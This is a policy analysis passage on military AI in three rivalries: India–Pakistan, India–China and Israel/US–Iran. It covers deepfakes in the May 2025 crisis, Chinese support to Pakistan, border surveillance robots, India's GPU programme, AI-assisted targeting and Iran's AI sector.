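AI-made fakes are easier to document because fact-checkers could examine them. CENJOWS (2025), an Indian defence think tank, describes cloned audio in which India's army chief seemed to order battalions to retreat. Global Voices' *Guns, gags, and trolls* (2025) describes a fabricated video in which Pakistan's military spokesman seemed to admit the loss of two jets. The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict* found that some deepfakes drew millions of views before anyone debunked them.

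Much of the false material was made without AI. CSOH's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025) found coordinated campaigns on both sides and video-game footage passed off as combat. *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo*, by the Indian fact-checkers at BOOM, traced other clips to foreign wars. Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026) recounts how Indian television channels falsely announced that Karachi had been destroyed and Pakistan's prime minister had surrendered. CENJOWS says the fake retreat order was quickly exposed, and there is no public evidence that any commander acted on a fake. Akhtar sees the larger danger in public opinion, since false reports of strikes on nuclear sites or of enormous victories can push leaders to escalate or make it harder for them to stop.

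### Money, institutions and exercises

India's defence budget for 2025–26 was about $81 billion, and Pakistan's was about $9 billion. In March 2024 India approved a national AI programme worth 104 billion rupees. That programme is mostly civilian, and none of these figures measures either country's spending on military AI. But India's larger budget means it can afford to build its own systems even if some fail, which Pakistan mostly cannot.

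India started early, in 2019, when it created a Defence AI Council under the defence minister and a Defence AI Project Agency to spread the technology through the armed forces. According to Khan, it has since tested AI in surveillance, air defence and loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. In October 2025 Sahni promised that the army would have its own large language model within six months.

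Pakistan's effort centres on its air force, which announced an AI centre in 2020 and now has several. In February 2026 it completed Golden Eagle, an exercise in which pilots operated alongside strike drones and loitering munitions under simulated jamming and degraded communications. The exercise also combined cyber, space and electronic operations, and Khan describes it as focused on AI-enabled, networked warfare. It is better evidence of what the air force wants to be able to do than of how well the software would work against an enemy that doesn't follow a planned scenario.

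The gap between India and Pakistan is wide in funding and domestically developed software, but it may be narrower in air combat. Pakistan did well on 7 May, partly because it had bought modern equipment from China.

### What China supplied

The May fighting was the first conflict of its kind to involve an armed force with modern Chinese weapons. The evidence is strong for only some of these weapons.

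| Chinese support | Evidence | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| J-10 fighter | A US official told Reuters that it took part in shooting down Indian aircraft | How many it hit, and with what |
| PL-15 air-to-air missile | India recovered debris | India says that the missiles missed, and some landed unexploded |
| HQ-9 air-defence system | Pakistan operates it, and a retired Indian general thinks it the likelier cause of any Indian losses | No public proof that it hit an aircraft |
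| Air-launched cruise missile | Indian media reported an attack on an S-400 air-defence system | Pakistan says that it destroyed part of the S-400, but has published no picture |
| Sensors and data links | Outside analysts suspect that Pakistan linked ground and airborne radars closely to its fighters | Whether this happened, and how much of the equipment was Chinese |
| Satellite data and live intelligence | Statements by Indian officials and analysts | Whether China supplied either during the fighting |

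The last row matters most for AI, because sending information during a battle is a different kind of help from delivering a fighter years earlier. Sood writes that, according to early assessments, China played a critical role in giving Pakistan real-time information for early warning, targeting and coordination, but he does not identify those assessments. Sahni spoke of "overt and covert" Chinese support without giving details, according to ThePrint. Indian officers may have intelligence they cannot publish, but they also have a motive to attribute the loss of aircraft to a stronger country's support for Pakistan.

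If the reports are accurate, Pakistan's ability to see the battlefield depends partly on China's willingness to share radar tracks and satellite images, which could change from one crisis to the next. A US–Chinese understanding about frontier AI would not cover this sharing, because it doesn't require a frontier model.

Pakistan depends on China only in part, since it also flies American F-16s and Swedish radar aircraft and used Turkish drones. Chinese equipment did not protect its airbases on 10 May. India had spent two days attacking radars and then used decoys together with long-range missiles, which may explain why Pakistan's early success in the air did not last.

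### Could AI find Pakistan's mobile missiles?

Pakistan puts many of its nuclear-capable missiles on trucks so that India cannot destroy them all in a surprise attack. In a crisis the trucks can leave their bases and hide. Akhtar lists six of these truck-mounted missile systems in service.

AI could help India look for Pakistan's missile launchers. Satellites, drones and radio receivers collect far more material than analysts can study. Software can pick out vehicles that resemble launchers, compare their movements with past patterns, and direct a second sensor to examine them more closely. It can then try to track each vehicle until a missile arrives. An attack meant to disarm Pakistan would have to do this for nearly every launcher at about the same time.

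Clary and Vipin Narang argued in *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), which Akhtar cites, that Indian officials were becoming more open to pre-emptive attacks on Pakistan's nuclear forces. They also pointed to India's purchases of accurate missiles, surveillance systems and missile defences, but did not claim that such an attack would be easy. Sood, by contrast, describes Indian policy as using nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear threats and says it has ruled out first use since 2003. Pakistan's planners have to consider India's capabilities as well as its stated policy.

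Sahni's figure of 94% falls far short of supporting their fears, as an invented example shows. Suppose that Pakistan had 50 mobile launchers and that India had a 94% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. India would miss three on average, and its chance of finding all 50 would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. Now suppose that the launchers were hidden among 5,000 similar trucks and that the software classified 94% of launchers and 94% of ordinary trucks correctly. It would flag 47 launchers and 300 other trucks, so only about one flagged vehicle in seven would be a launcher.

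The task gets harder once a sensor loses sight of a truck. At 40 kilometres an hour, the truck can travel almost 7 kilometres in ten minutes, which expands the search area to some 140 square kilometres. Horowitz and colleagues raised this problem of real-time tracking. Edward Geist's argument that AI may help the side that hides also applies, since Pakistan could use decoys, keep its radios silent, or vary the habits that a model had learned from 26 years of data.

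We can learn little about this problem from the fighting in May. India hit airbases, which are fixed targets. Its army says it located guns and missile units near the border, where it has watched the same formations for decades. Nuclear launchers hidden deep inside Pakistan would be harder to target, and there is no public evidence that India tried to track them.

An accuracy too low to tempt India to strike could still frighten Pakistan. In the invented example, an Indian leader would have to accept that about three of Pakistan's 50 launchers might survive to fire at Indian cities, but a Pakistani leader would fear losing the other 47. Missile defence adds to that fear because it might stop the few missiles that remained. Pakistan says it is developing the Ababeel, a missile able to carry several warheads, for this reason. Khan warns that leaders who believe the enemy is tracking their bases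 and command posts may feel pressure to act first. Nur Khan air base is just over a mile from the headquarters that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations. Clary said in the Reuters story carried by BusinessWorld that the strike there may have looked more dangerous to Pakistan than India intended.

### Two readings of the crisis

Akhtar believes Pakistan's deterrent worked because it prevented a general war, and she reads the absence of a National Command Authority meeting as deliberate restraint. She worries about India's attempt to make punitive strikes routine. If the world accepts such strikes, she argues, Pakistan will get the blame for escalation whenever it responds, even though India fired across the border first.

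On the Indian reading, the same fact, that the war stayed limited, shows that India can punish Pakistan without nuclear war. India has tested this in stages. In 2016 its soldiers raided militant positions just across the Line of Control. In 2019 its aircraft bombed a site outside Kashmir, and in 2025 it struck Pakistan's Punjabi heartland and then airbases. On 12 May 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi called this a "new normal". He said India would answer terrorist attacks on its own terms, would not give in to "nuclear blackmail", and would treat governments that sponsor terrorists no differently from the terrorists themselves.

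Both readings can be true of May 2025, since Pakistan's nuclear weapons may have prevented an invasion even though they did not prevent air strikes. It is harder to show that those weapons made India stop. Clary thinks that India could have continued but judged that more strikes were not worth the losses and danger. Fear of nuclear war could have been part of that judgement, but so could the loss of aircraft or a belief that India had already made its point.

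The Indian reading has a different weakness, because being able to strike Pakistan is of limited use if the strikes do not reduce terrorism. The attacks of 2019 and 2025 both came after earlier Indian retaliation. Sood himself concludes that Indian action is not enough to change Pakistan's behaviour and that, with current capabilities, it mainly satisfies opinion at home. Pakistan's conventional response in May did not make India renounce future strikes, which is a similar weakness in Akhtar's argument.

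BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) suggests that such crises have ended before disaster partly because each side has trusted the other not to force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear escalation. In 2025 both could claim victory, India by pointing to the damaged airbases and Pakistan to the downed jets. If each now believes its own version, it may expect to do at least as well next time. Modi's statement also suggests that India's first strikes in another crisis might include military targets, which would leave Pakistan less room for a small response.

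### Are the two sides answering each other's purchases?

In an arms race, each side buys weapons because of what the other has bought. Two countries can modernise at the same time without racing, so judging whether they are in a race means looking at why and when each bought its weapons.

The best evidence of a race since May 2025 concerns missiles. In August 2025 Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command to handle its conventional missiles. Akhtar presents it as a response to the crisis and says it would give Pakistan more ways to hit back without nuclear weapons. Pakistan tested a new cruise missile for its Fatah series in May 2026, and China has reportedly offered it the HQ-19, which is meant to intercept ballistic missiles. India is also building a conventional rocket force. In July 2025 it ordered six airborne radar aircraft, which might help its pilots against long-range missiles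 such as the PL-15.

The evidence about AI is more one-sided and mostly shows Pakistan responding to India. Khan writes that Pakistan's army is investing in AI-enabled surveillance, cyber capabilities and drones primarily to counter India's growing technological advantage. The Golden Eagle exercise fits that pattern, though Pakistan's air force had been building AI centres since 2020 and might have held it anyway. Indian AI projects that respond to Pakistani ones are hard to find. India set up its defence AI bodies in 2019 and ordered Akashteer two years before the fighting. Sahni said that the Indian army's tools were not aimed at any single country and that it would use them along all of India's borders.

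Pakistan therefore seems to be reacting to India in both missiles and AI, while India reacts to Pakistan mainly in missiles and air defence. Much of India's other spending is a response to China. After its soldiers clashed with Chinese troops in 2020, India moved some of the army's main attacking formations from the Pakistani front to the Chinese one, and its new rocket force is meant for use against both countries. Pakistan still has to plan for the weapons India bought with China in mind.

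## India and China: a disputed border between unequal AI powers

The rivalry between India and China is unusual because China is a party to great-power AI deterrence. If Washington and Beijing deterred each other from pursuing frontier projects, India would benefit from China's restraint without promising anything in return. China could still send more drones and robots to the Himalayas, since these do not need a frontier model. India has no AI project large enough to be worth sabotaging. If it built one to keep up with China, Beijing would have the same motive to sabotage it as it has under MAIM to sabotage an American project.

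### The border since Galwan

India and China have never agreed on their border. The Line of Actual Control (LAC), about 3,488 kilometres long, separates the land each side holds, but each draws it differently, so patrols sometimes meet on ground that both consider theirs. China also claims the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh, at the eastern end of the border. Clashes in 2020, the worst of them in the Galwan Valley in Ladakh, killed 20 Indian and four Chinese soldiers, according to *India says border peace critical to ties with China* (2026), a Reuters report in News India Times. Both armies then massed tens of thousands of troops in the area.

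The standoff lasted until October 2024, when the two governments agreed on patrols at Depsang and Demchok, the last two points of friction in Ladakh. China reduced its forces along the Line of Actual Control (LAC) the following year. India's defence ministry counted ten Chinese combined-arms brigades along the line and ten more in training areas behind it. Hindustan Times' *Chinese troop deployment along LAC fell in 2025, says defence ministry report* (2026) puts the force on the line at 40,000 to 50,000 soldiers, compared with more than 60,000 in Ladakh alone before the agreement.

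In 2026 the tension moved to the eastern part of the border. Indian media reported that in late July a Chinese patrol had come 2.5 kilometres into Indian-held territory near Taksing, in Arunachal Pradesh, and that Chinese soldiers returned in August and pitched tents. An Indian defence spokesman called the reports unsubstantiated, and Beijing described the border as "generally stable". But the head of India's border police later confirmed face-offs at several places, according to The Indian Express' *India-China LAC face-off* (2026), which found no reports of violence. Xi Jinping still travelled to India in September, for the first time in seven years. Senior commanders met that month and again in November. The November talks are believed to have lasted more than a week, according to Hindustan Times' *India-China military commanders’ talks focus on border management, outstanding issues along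 LAC*.

### What the two armies use on the plateau

The most detailed account of Chinese equipment, *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026), finds that every major army formation in China's Western Theatre Command, which faces India, has shown four-legged robots in exercises since 2024. Some carry supplies or scout with cameras and thermal sensors, while others, called robot wolves, carry rifles. In July 2025 a unit at 5,300 metres used a robot and drones to scout a mock enemy barracks. In December another unit, above 4,300 metres, used robots to clear mines, fire weapons and deliver medical supplies.

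Younten concludes that a robotic arms race in the Himalayas is already under way, but his evidence comes from Chinese state media and official army accounts. A televised drill shows that a unit had some working robots that day, but not how many it owns or whether they patrol the border. He acknowledges that outsiders cannot verify these sources, that the robots' batteries reportedly last less than five hours, and that many Chinese units lack the skill to use them in combat. He also describes a doctrine in which robots support soldiers and do not replace human decisions.

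There is independent evidence for some Chinese surveillance equipment. State media reported that border troops in Tibet were getting better sensors. Dominguez and Edwards, in *PLA enhancing ISTAR capabilities of border defence troops in Tibet*, then used satellite images to place the site beside the Bum La pass, where the two armies fought in 1962. Police drones in Tibet are also well documented in procurement records studied by the campaign group Tibet Watch, but the police use them mainly to watch Tibetans. In July 2026, China announced a drone research centre whose planned uses include border patrol.

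India had about 140 AI-based surveillance systems along its borders with China and Pakistan by October 2023, according to *Indian army ramps up AI, but how effective will it be?* (Krishnan, 2023). These systems combine images from cameras and drones with data from radar and other sensors. The software looks for intrusions and distinguishes people from machines, so soldiers spend less time watching screens, according to *140 artificial intelligence-based systems along border to keep watch on China, Pak* (Banerjee). Jagran's *चीन सीमा पर आईटीबीपी की बड़ी तैयारी* reported in October 2026 that India's border police had formed drone platoons in all their border battalions facing China.

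Other Indian systems are still being tested, on order or planned. An exercise in Sikkim in July 2025 tested AI-linked sensors. In October 2026 the army ordered 225 small drones after tests at up to 17,500 feet. It also wants to be able to operate more than 20,000 drones along the LAC and 10,000 on the western front, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian Army to monitor low-altitude airspace along China, Pakistan borders*. Reaching those numbers may take years, because Indian industry could not supply some specialised drones, loitering munitions and counter-drone systems during the May 2025 fighting, as the defence ministry admits in its annual report.

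In February 2026 the Indian Army exhibited an AI cloud service with no outside connection, a portable unit for posts without a network, and software that forecasts avalanches and landslides (Indian Defense News, *Indian Army Accelerates AI Transformation For Multi-Domain Warfare And Self-Reliance*, 2026). All three would be useful in the mountains, but the exhibition is not evidence that frontline units have them.

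### India's AI programme and the gap with China

India's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of 104 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion) over five years. According to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026), computing gets the largest share, about 45.6 billion rupees, while home-built models get 19.7 billion and a platform for datasets gets only 2 billion.

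Private companies supply most of the graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that train and run AI models. The government pays part of the cost for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies, which pay about 65 rupees (less than one US dollar) an hour for each GPU. The pool grew from 38,000 GPUs in February 2026 to more than 45,000 by June. The head of the programme expected about 100,000 by the end of the year, according to The Indian Express's *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* (2026). Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the winning suppliers will probably also sell some of the new capacity abroad.

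The programme has granted little computing time for the size of its GPU pool. By August 2026 the government had granted 9.3 million subsidised GPU hours to 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 45,000 GPUs running together would supply that in less than nine days. The average grant is about 39,000 hours. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using about 2.8 million GPU hours, roughly 70 times the average grant, to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. The ratio is approximate because the chips differ, and a comparison with a newer Chinese model would probably be worse for India.

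The Indian government has chosen 20 proposals for home-built models, 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, and 8 for small language models. In November 2026 it presented three finished models. Socket AI trained the largest, EKA-1, on 7.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. EKA-1 has 26 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. The other two, Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, are much smaller. EKA-1 can run on computers with no outside connection, and officials say the others can too. This could make the models useful to an army even if they are far less capable than the best ones.

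Sarvam, another company with state support, shows how hard it is to replace foreign models. In June 2026 the government planned to take a 1–2% stake in the company during a $300 million funding round, in return for subsidised computing. By November Sarvam had announced a service for running open-weight models, several of them Chinese. This suggests that it expects customers to want Chinese models, even though India subsidises it to build its own. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* blames the difficulty of replacing foreign models on a policy that supports selected companies without building an industry around them.

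India depends on American companies for the hardware as well. The suppliers for the latest GPU contracts include Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon's cloud business and Google, and Dhīr's developer trained its models on Google's chips. Tata's planned factory in Gujarat will make chips with features of 28 to 110 nanometres, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). It could make chips for cars or radios, but they could not replace Nvidia's recent Blackwell processors, which are in the 4-nanometre range. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on technology supply chains, in February 2026.

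India's dependence on Chinese components is harder to measure. China exported $109 billion of goods to India in 2024 and supplies technology and materials that Indian manufacturers need, according to Mint's *India, China hold fresh talks on management of border's western section* (2025). The export figure covers the whole economy, so it does not show how many Chinese parts are in India's AI servers or army drones. China also depends on foreign technology, since its army has tried to buy Nvidia chips for robot dogs, according to Younten.

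Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that India should subsidise data collection in its many languages rather than computing, because computing gets cheaper without public money and nobody else will collect the data. This argument is good if India wants useful models at a fixed level of ability, but weaker if it wants to keep pace with China, because it would then need the newest chips while they were still scarce and expensive.

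### From Washington to Islamabad

Military AI in Asia is often described as a chain in which American moves alarm China, Chinese moves alarm India, and Indian moves alarm Pakistan. In The Diplomat's *South Asia’s Nuclear Dilemma in the Age of the Intelligent Bomb*, Trisha Ray writes of a "cascading effect" that begins with China's use of AI in nuclear systems. She quotes General Bipin Rawat, India's army chief in 2019, who said that China was spending heavily on AI and added, "We cannot be left behind." Ray also notes that China's nuclear posture is directed at the United States. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Topychkanov, 2020) notes that Pakistan's nuclear doctrine, by contrast, centres on India.

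Four-legged robots are a concrete test because the United States, China and India all have them. The American military's Vision 60 robot carries a gun for shooting down drones, and Younten writes that China wants to give its robots a similar ability. But he also gives a local reason for China's interest in robots, since they don't get sick at high altitude as soldiers from the lowlands do. China has also used armed robots in a landing exercise aimed at Taiwan. Its army might therefore have wanted them regardless of what the Americans built.

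The link from China's robots to India's is weaker still. Younten presents India's robots as a response to China's, but the Indian army received its first 100 in June 2024, and the first public sign he finds of such robots in China's Tibet Military Region dates from that September. India may have had earlier intelligence, but the public record does not show that it was reacting to China. Many of India's robots are also on its frontier with Pakistan, where hundreds now help soldiers look for infiltrators along the Line of Control and the border in Jammu, according to Indian Defense News' *Indian Army's Robotic Mules Strengthen Border Surveillance Along J&K Frontiers* (2026).

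No public evidence shows that Pakistan has responded to these robots. Younten thinks China might sell Pakistan its own, but he has not confirmed that it has transferred any. Even if China did, Pakistan might be buying them because its supplier offered them, not in response to India.

Rockets fit the chain better, although they are not an AI capability. Hindustan Times attributes India's new rocket units partly to the Chinese rocket regiments that arrived opposite Ladakh after 2020, but it also mentions the rockets that Pakistan fired in May 2025. Pakistan's weapons therefore helped prompt the Indian ones that now worry Pakistan, so the last link in the chain runs in both directions. India's drone plans also have mixed causes. The target for the Chinese border is twice that for the western front, which suggests that China matters more, but the army took over monitoring low-altitude airspace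 after Pakistan's drone attacks.

Even where China does react to the United States, the effect on India may be small. Western Theatre Command covers nearly half of China's land, but only about a quarter of the Chinese army serves there, according to *A Baseline Assessment of the PLA Army's Border Reinforcement Operations*, published by the US Army War College. The fall in Chinese deployments in 2025 is also evidence against a strong chain of reactions from the United States through China to India. India's defence ministry credits the fall to talks between India and China, and it happened without any agreement on AI between Washington and Beijing. The chain is more plausible for nuclear forces, because missiles that China builds with the United States in mind can also reach India, whereas robots in Tibet are meant for use against India or Tibetans.

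### Does India need a frontier model?

In The Indian Express' *AI is reshaping warfare*, a retired lieutenant general who led the Indian army's training command argues that India needs military AI under its own control. The general compares the present to the Manhattan Project and reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model, in the operation to capture Venezuela's president. The general also claims that Mythos, another Anthropic model, can disable any enemy operating system. That is an exaggeration, but a Chinese lead in models that find and exploit software flaws would be a danger to India that better border cameras could not counter.

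The general's own list of purchases is mostly narrower. It includes software that combines battlefield data, programs that coordinate drone swarms, more satellites, and a target of five million drones by 2028. The aim is "asymmetric deterrence", which here means making a war damaging for a stronger China without matching its strength. India could do most of this with specialised software. The army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, has similar priorities: real-time surveillance from many sensors, long-range precision weapons and advanced artillery (Rana, 2026, *Army gearing up for a two-and-a-half front challenge*).

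Supporters of a frontier effort can reply that India has spread its computing too thinly. In *India's AI compute race*, Akshita Singh quotes Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY, who would give the subsidised GPUs to a few strong laboratories because scale matters so much at the frontier. With all 9.3 million GPU-hours, one laboratory could in principle repeat DeepSeek's 2024 training run about three times. That would be a large step for India, but it would only catch up with an old model and would leave nothing for the other 236 projects.

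Independence is a better reason for India to build its own models. A foreign company or government could cut off access to its models during a crisis, while a model India had already trained could keep running on machines inside the country. But smaller models offer the same protection for much less money, and an open-weight model can also run without its developer's consent. A frontier programme would need a steady supply of new American chips, so it would make India more dependent on the United States for years.

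The case for narrow systems is stronger at the border itself. Soldiers there need to know whether a patrol has crossed a ridge or an avalanche is likely, often at posts with no connection to a distant data centre. Frontier capability matters more for cyber defence, where India's present programme offers no obvious way to match China. Even at the border, narrow systems have limits. A sensor at Taksing could show exactly where the Chinese had pitched their tents, but it could not settle whose land they were on. Better surveillance might also lead to more face-offs if India sent soldiers to meet every patrol it detected.

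## Israel and Iran: an AI-equipped military against a sanctioned state

Unlike India, Israel tries to keep its enemy from acquiring the most dangerous weapons. Partly for that reason, it attacked Iran in June 2025 and again, with the United States, on 28 February 2026. Israel and the United States both used AI to help choose targets. Sanctions have cut Iran off from most advanced chips, and it seems to have used AI mainly for hacking and propaganda. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent for MAIM, so this rivalry also gives some idea of how prevention works in practice.

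### From sensor data to a target list

The main American decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one shared picture of the battlefield, then identifies likely targets and proposes courses of action. After a strike, it helps assess the damage and produces a new list of targets, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven also ranks targets and helps choose the weapon for each. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a serving US Air Force officer, describes Anthropic's Claude as an extra "reasoning layer" inside Maven.

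Israel's "Operational Data and AI Factory" merges sensor, video, text and audio data for the whole army and helps with attack planning and targeting, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Deploys AI Agents Across Multiple Fronts*, citing the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. Another system, LOCHEM, handled all the planning for the attacks on Iran. Colonel Rotem Beshi, who commands the unit that runs LOCHEM, told The Jerusalem Post that the unit's software helped set priorities and plan whole waves of attacks. Beshi also said that Israel and the United States had built a shared picture of the battlefield, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *이스라엘 “AI로 이란 목표물 공습”···‘AI 전쟁’ 속 민간 피해 우려 목소리*.

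A person is supposed to check the software's recommendation before the order to fire. The Israeli army described this process in Gaza in June 2024. Its Habsora system, also called the Gospel, pointed analysts towards objects that might belong to armed groups. An analyst then had to investigate each one independently, and an authorised officer had to approve it. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) sets this account beside the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine and Local Call interviewed about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target and had "zero added value as a human". Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, charges that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Israel disputes the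 officers' account and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

The 20-second check may not be typical of the strikes on Iran, where many targets were air defences and factories, which are easier to identify than a member of an armed group. A high number of targets also doesn't force reviewers to hurry if there are enough of them. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets in a day would take 125 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, which a large air force could find. But O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes the former US official Steven Feldstein as saying that reviewers have very little time and that mistakes will follow.

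On the first day of the 2026 war, a strike hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor counts 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children, while Klare gives more than 170 dead. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were involved, but the Pentagon has not released its findings. According to press reports, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. If the intelligence was outdated, a longer review of the recommendation might not have saved the school unless the reviewer also had recent information about the site. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such errors often begin with an assumption that nobody challenges, and that AI can make them happen faster. He worries most about whether anyone checks the results after a strike.

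### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Just after midnight on 13 June 2025, small explosive drones attacked Iranian air-defence radars and communications. Israeli commandos had reportedly hidden them inside Iran months earlier. Minutes later more than 200 aircraft began striking over 100 nuclear and military targets, according to CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots*. One officer said AI had helped the Israelis sift quickly through the data they had obtained, according to an Associated Press report carried by Euronews (2025). AI was only one part of the operation, which had taken years to prepare and relied heavily on spies. The United States joined the war by bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. That December the Israeli army applied one of the lessons of the war by merging several units into a dedicated AI division, Calcalist reported.

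The second war began on 28 February 2026. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders. A US official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Israel was responsible for the strikes on leaders. The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, according to O'Connor, 13,000 after one month. The White House says American forces struck 13,000 targets over 38 days, including 2,000 command centres, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial sites.

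Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that strikes of such speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. There is reason to doubt this about the first day, because the American military managed about half as many strikes on the first day of the Iraq war in 2003, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Iran War* (2026). Planners can also prepare the first day's targets over months. Fast software should help most in the following weeks, when they need new targets every day. But after the first day, the Americans hit about 325 targets a day by the White House's figures, less than a third of the opening rate. A shortage of munitions may explain part of the fall, since the war depleted the US stock of Tomahawk cruise missiles.

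Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted" by July. He maintains that the campaign met its military objectives in less than 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours. On 17 June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum meant to end the war, but it had collapsed by mid-July, and the United States reimposed a naval blockade that month. In late November the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

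In early December the fighting was mostly over the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Persian Gulf. Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, said on 4 December that the strait would stay closed until Iran's seven conditions were "fully met". By then American forces had turned back or redirected 163 vessels, and oil cost well over 30% more than before the war, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Iranian drones and missiles hit at least 15 commercial ships under American protection in the second half of November, as Swan, Schmitt and Bergman report in *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates*. The United States had lost 69 large drones since February, including about a quarter of its Reaper fleet. American aircraft were striking missile and air-defence sites along the strait almost every other day, but the attacks on shipping had not slowed.

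Former officials told O'Connor that the targeting systems mostly did what their designers intended. Feldstein argues that leaders mistook the speed and scale of the strikes for progress towards victory. The worked example on limited attacks describes a similar danger, in which new technology lowers a government's estimate of the risk without lowering the risk itself. The record is consistent with his view but does not prove it, because nobody outside the two governments knows what losses leaders expected from the war, or whether they would have attacked without AI.

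### Iran's AI sector

In March 2025 Iran presented a prototype of a national AI platform, which nearly 100 researchers and experts had worked on with Sharif University of Technology. It includes language models and runs on the country's domestic network, so it should keep working under sanctions or without internet access. Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) reports that the government planned to release the final version in March 2026. That month, Iran was at war and under an internet blackout that lasted 88 days.

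Before the 2026 war, Vice-President Hossein Afshin also said that Iran had obtained the equipment for a national GPU farm and would have it running by late September, perhaps after a slight delay "due to the country's circumstances". Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* does not give the number of processors, which rules out a comparison with India's 45,000.

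Iranian officials have spoken of investing $20 billion in AI, but the government has earmarked only $115 million, according to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips*. That is roughly a ninth of the budget of India's national programme. Officials mentioned the $20 billion early on and never budgeted it, so the gap may reflect careless statements more than cancelled projects. Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price for chips on the grey market. At that price, the entire $115 million would buy chips that a country free of sanctions could get for about $38 million.

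Besides limited funding, Iran's AI sector faces frequent power cuts and has no access to American cloud services, and many AI graduates leave the country. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute expects Iran to keep smuggling small batches of older chips while Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates buy the newest ones directly from the United States.

Accounts of Iran's research differ more. One ranking puts the country 15th for AI publications, and The National treats this as a strength. But Hossein Asadi, who represents Sharif University in the platform project, said at the platform's launch that the number of research articles was declining. Even if the ranking is right, Iran would still need chips and electricity to train a large model. It has no frontier project of the kind MAIM is meant to deter and is unlikely to have one soon.

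### What AI did for Iran

The fullest account of Iran's wartime use of AI is Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (July 2026). Recorded Future sells threat intelligence to more than 1,900 businesses and government organisations and recommends its own platform to customers worried about Iran, so it has a commercial reason to make digital threats look serious. Even so, it reaches the fairly modest main conclusion that AI sped up what Iranian hackers and propagandists were already doing and gave them few new abilities.

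Google found that one Iranian hacking group had used its Gemini model to write and debug malicious tools, and to invent a persona that would appeal to a particular victim. On weaker evidence, researchers inferred that several pieces of malware were partly AI-written, because the code contained emojis, which human programmers rarely put there. The security firm HarfangLab studied one campaign that resembled earlier Iranian operations and concluded that AI had not made up for the attackers' lack of technical understanding.

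Recorded Future thinks AI benefits Iran most in propaganda. One group that makes animated videos mocking President Trump can produce a two-minute film in about 24 hours. The group calls itself independent, though a representative told the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer. Iranian diplomatic accounts drew nearly a billion views in 50 days, many of them presumably for AI-made memes, but view counts are weak evidence that the posts changed anyone's mind about the war.

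Iran's use of AI on the battlefield remains unconfirmed. In the years before the war, Iranian commanders often boasted of it, and the Revolutionary Guard claimed that its drones had fired missiles that locked on to moving targets by themselves. Between 28 February and 1 June 2026, no published examination of a downed Iranian drone identified AI components. In its wartime statements, the Guard praised hypersonic weapons and large salvos, and mentioned AI only when threatening foreign technology companies and data centres. However, Ukraine found an Nvidia AI module in an Iranian-designed drone that Russia launched in 2025, and Russia has reportedly sent drone parts to Iran. Iran may therefore have had such drones without public confirmation, especially since militaries often keep their studies of enemy wreckage secret.

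Iran has done most of its damage with missiles, cheap drones, mines and its position beside the strait, none of which requires much AI. The attackers' advantage over Iran in AI was probably larger than in any other war between states so far, but Iran still closed the strait to most of the ships it wanted to stop.

### Prevention instead of mutual deterrence

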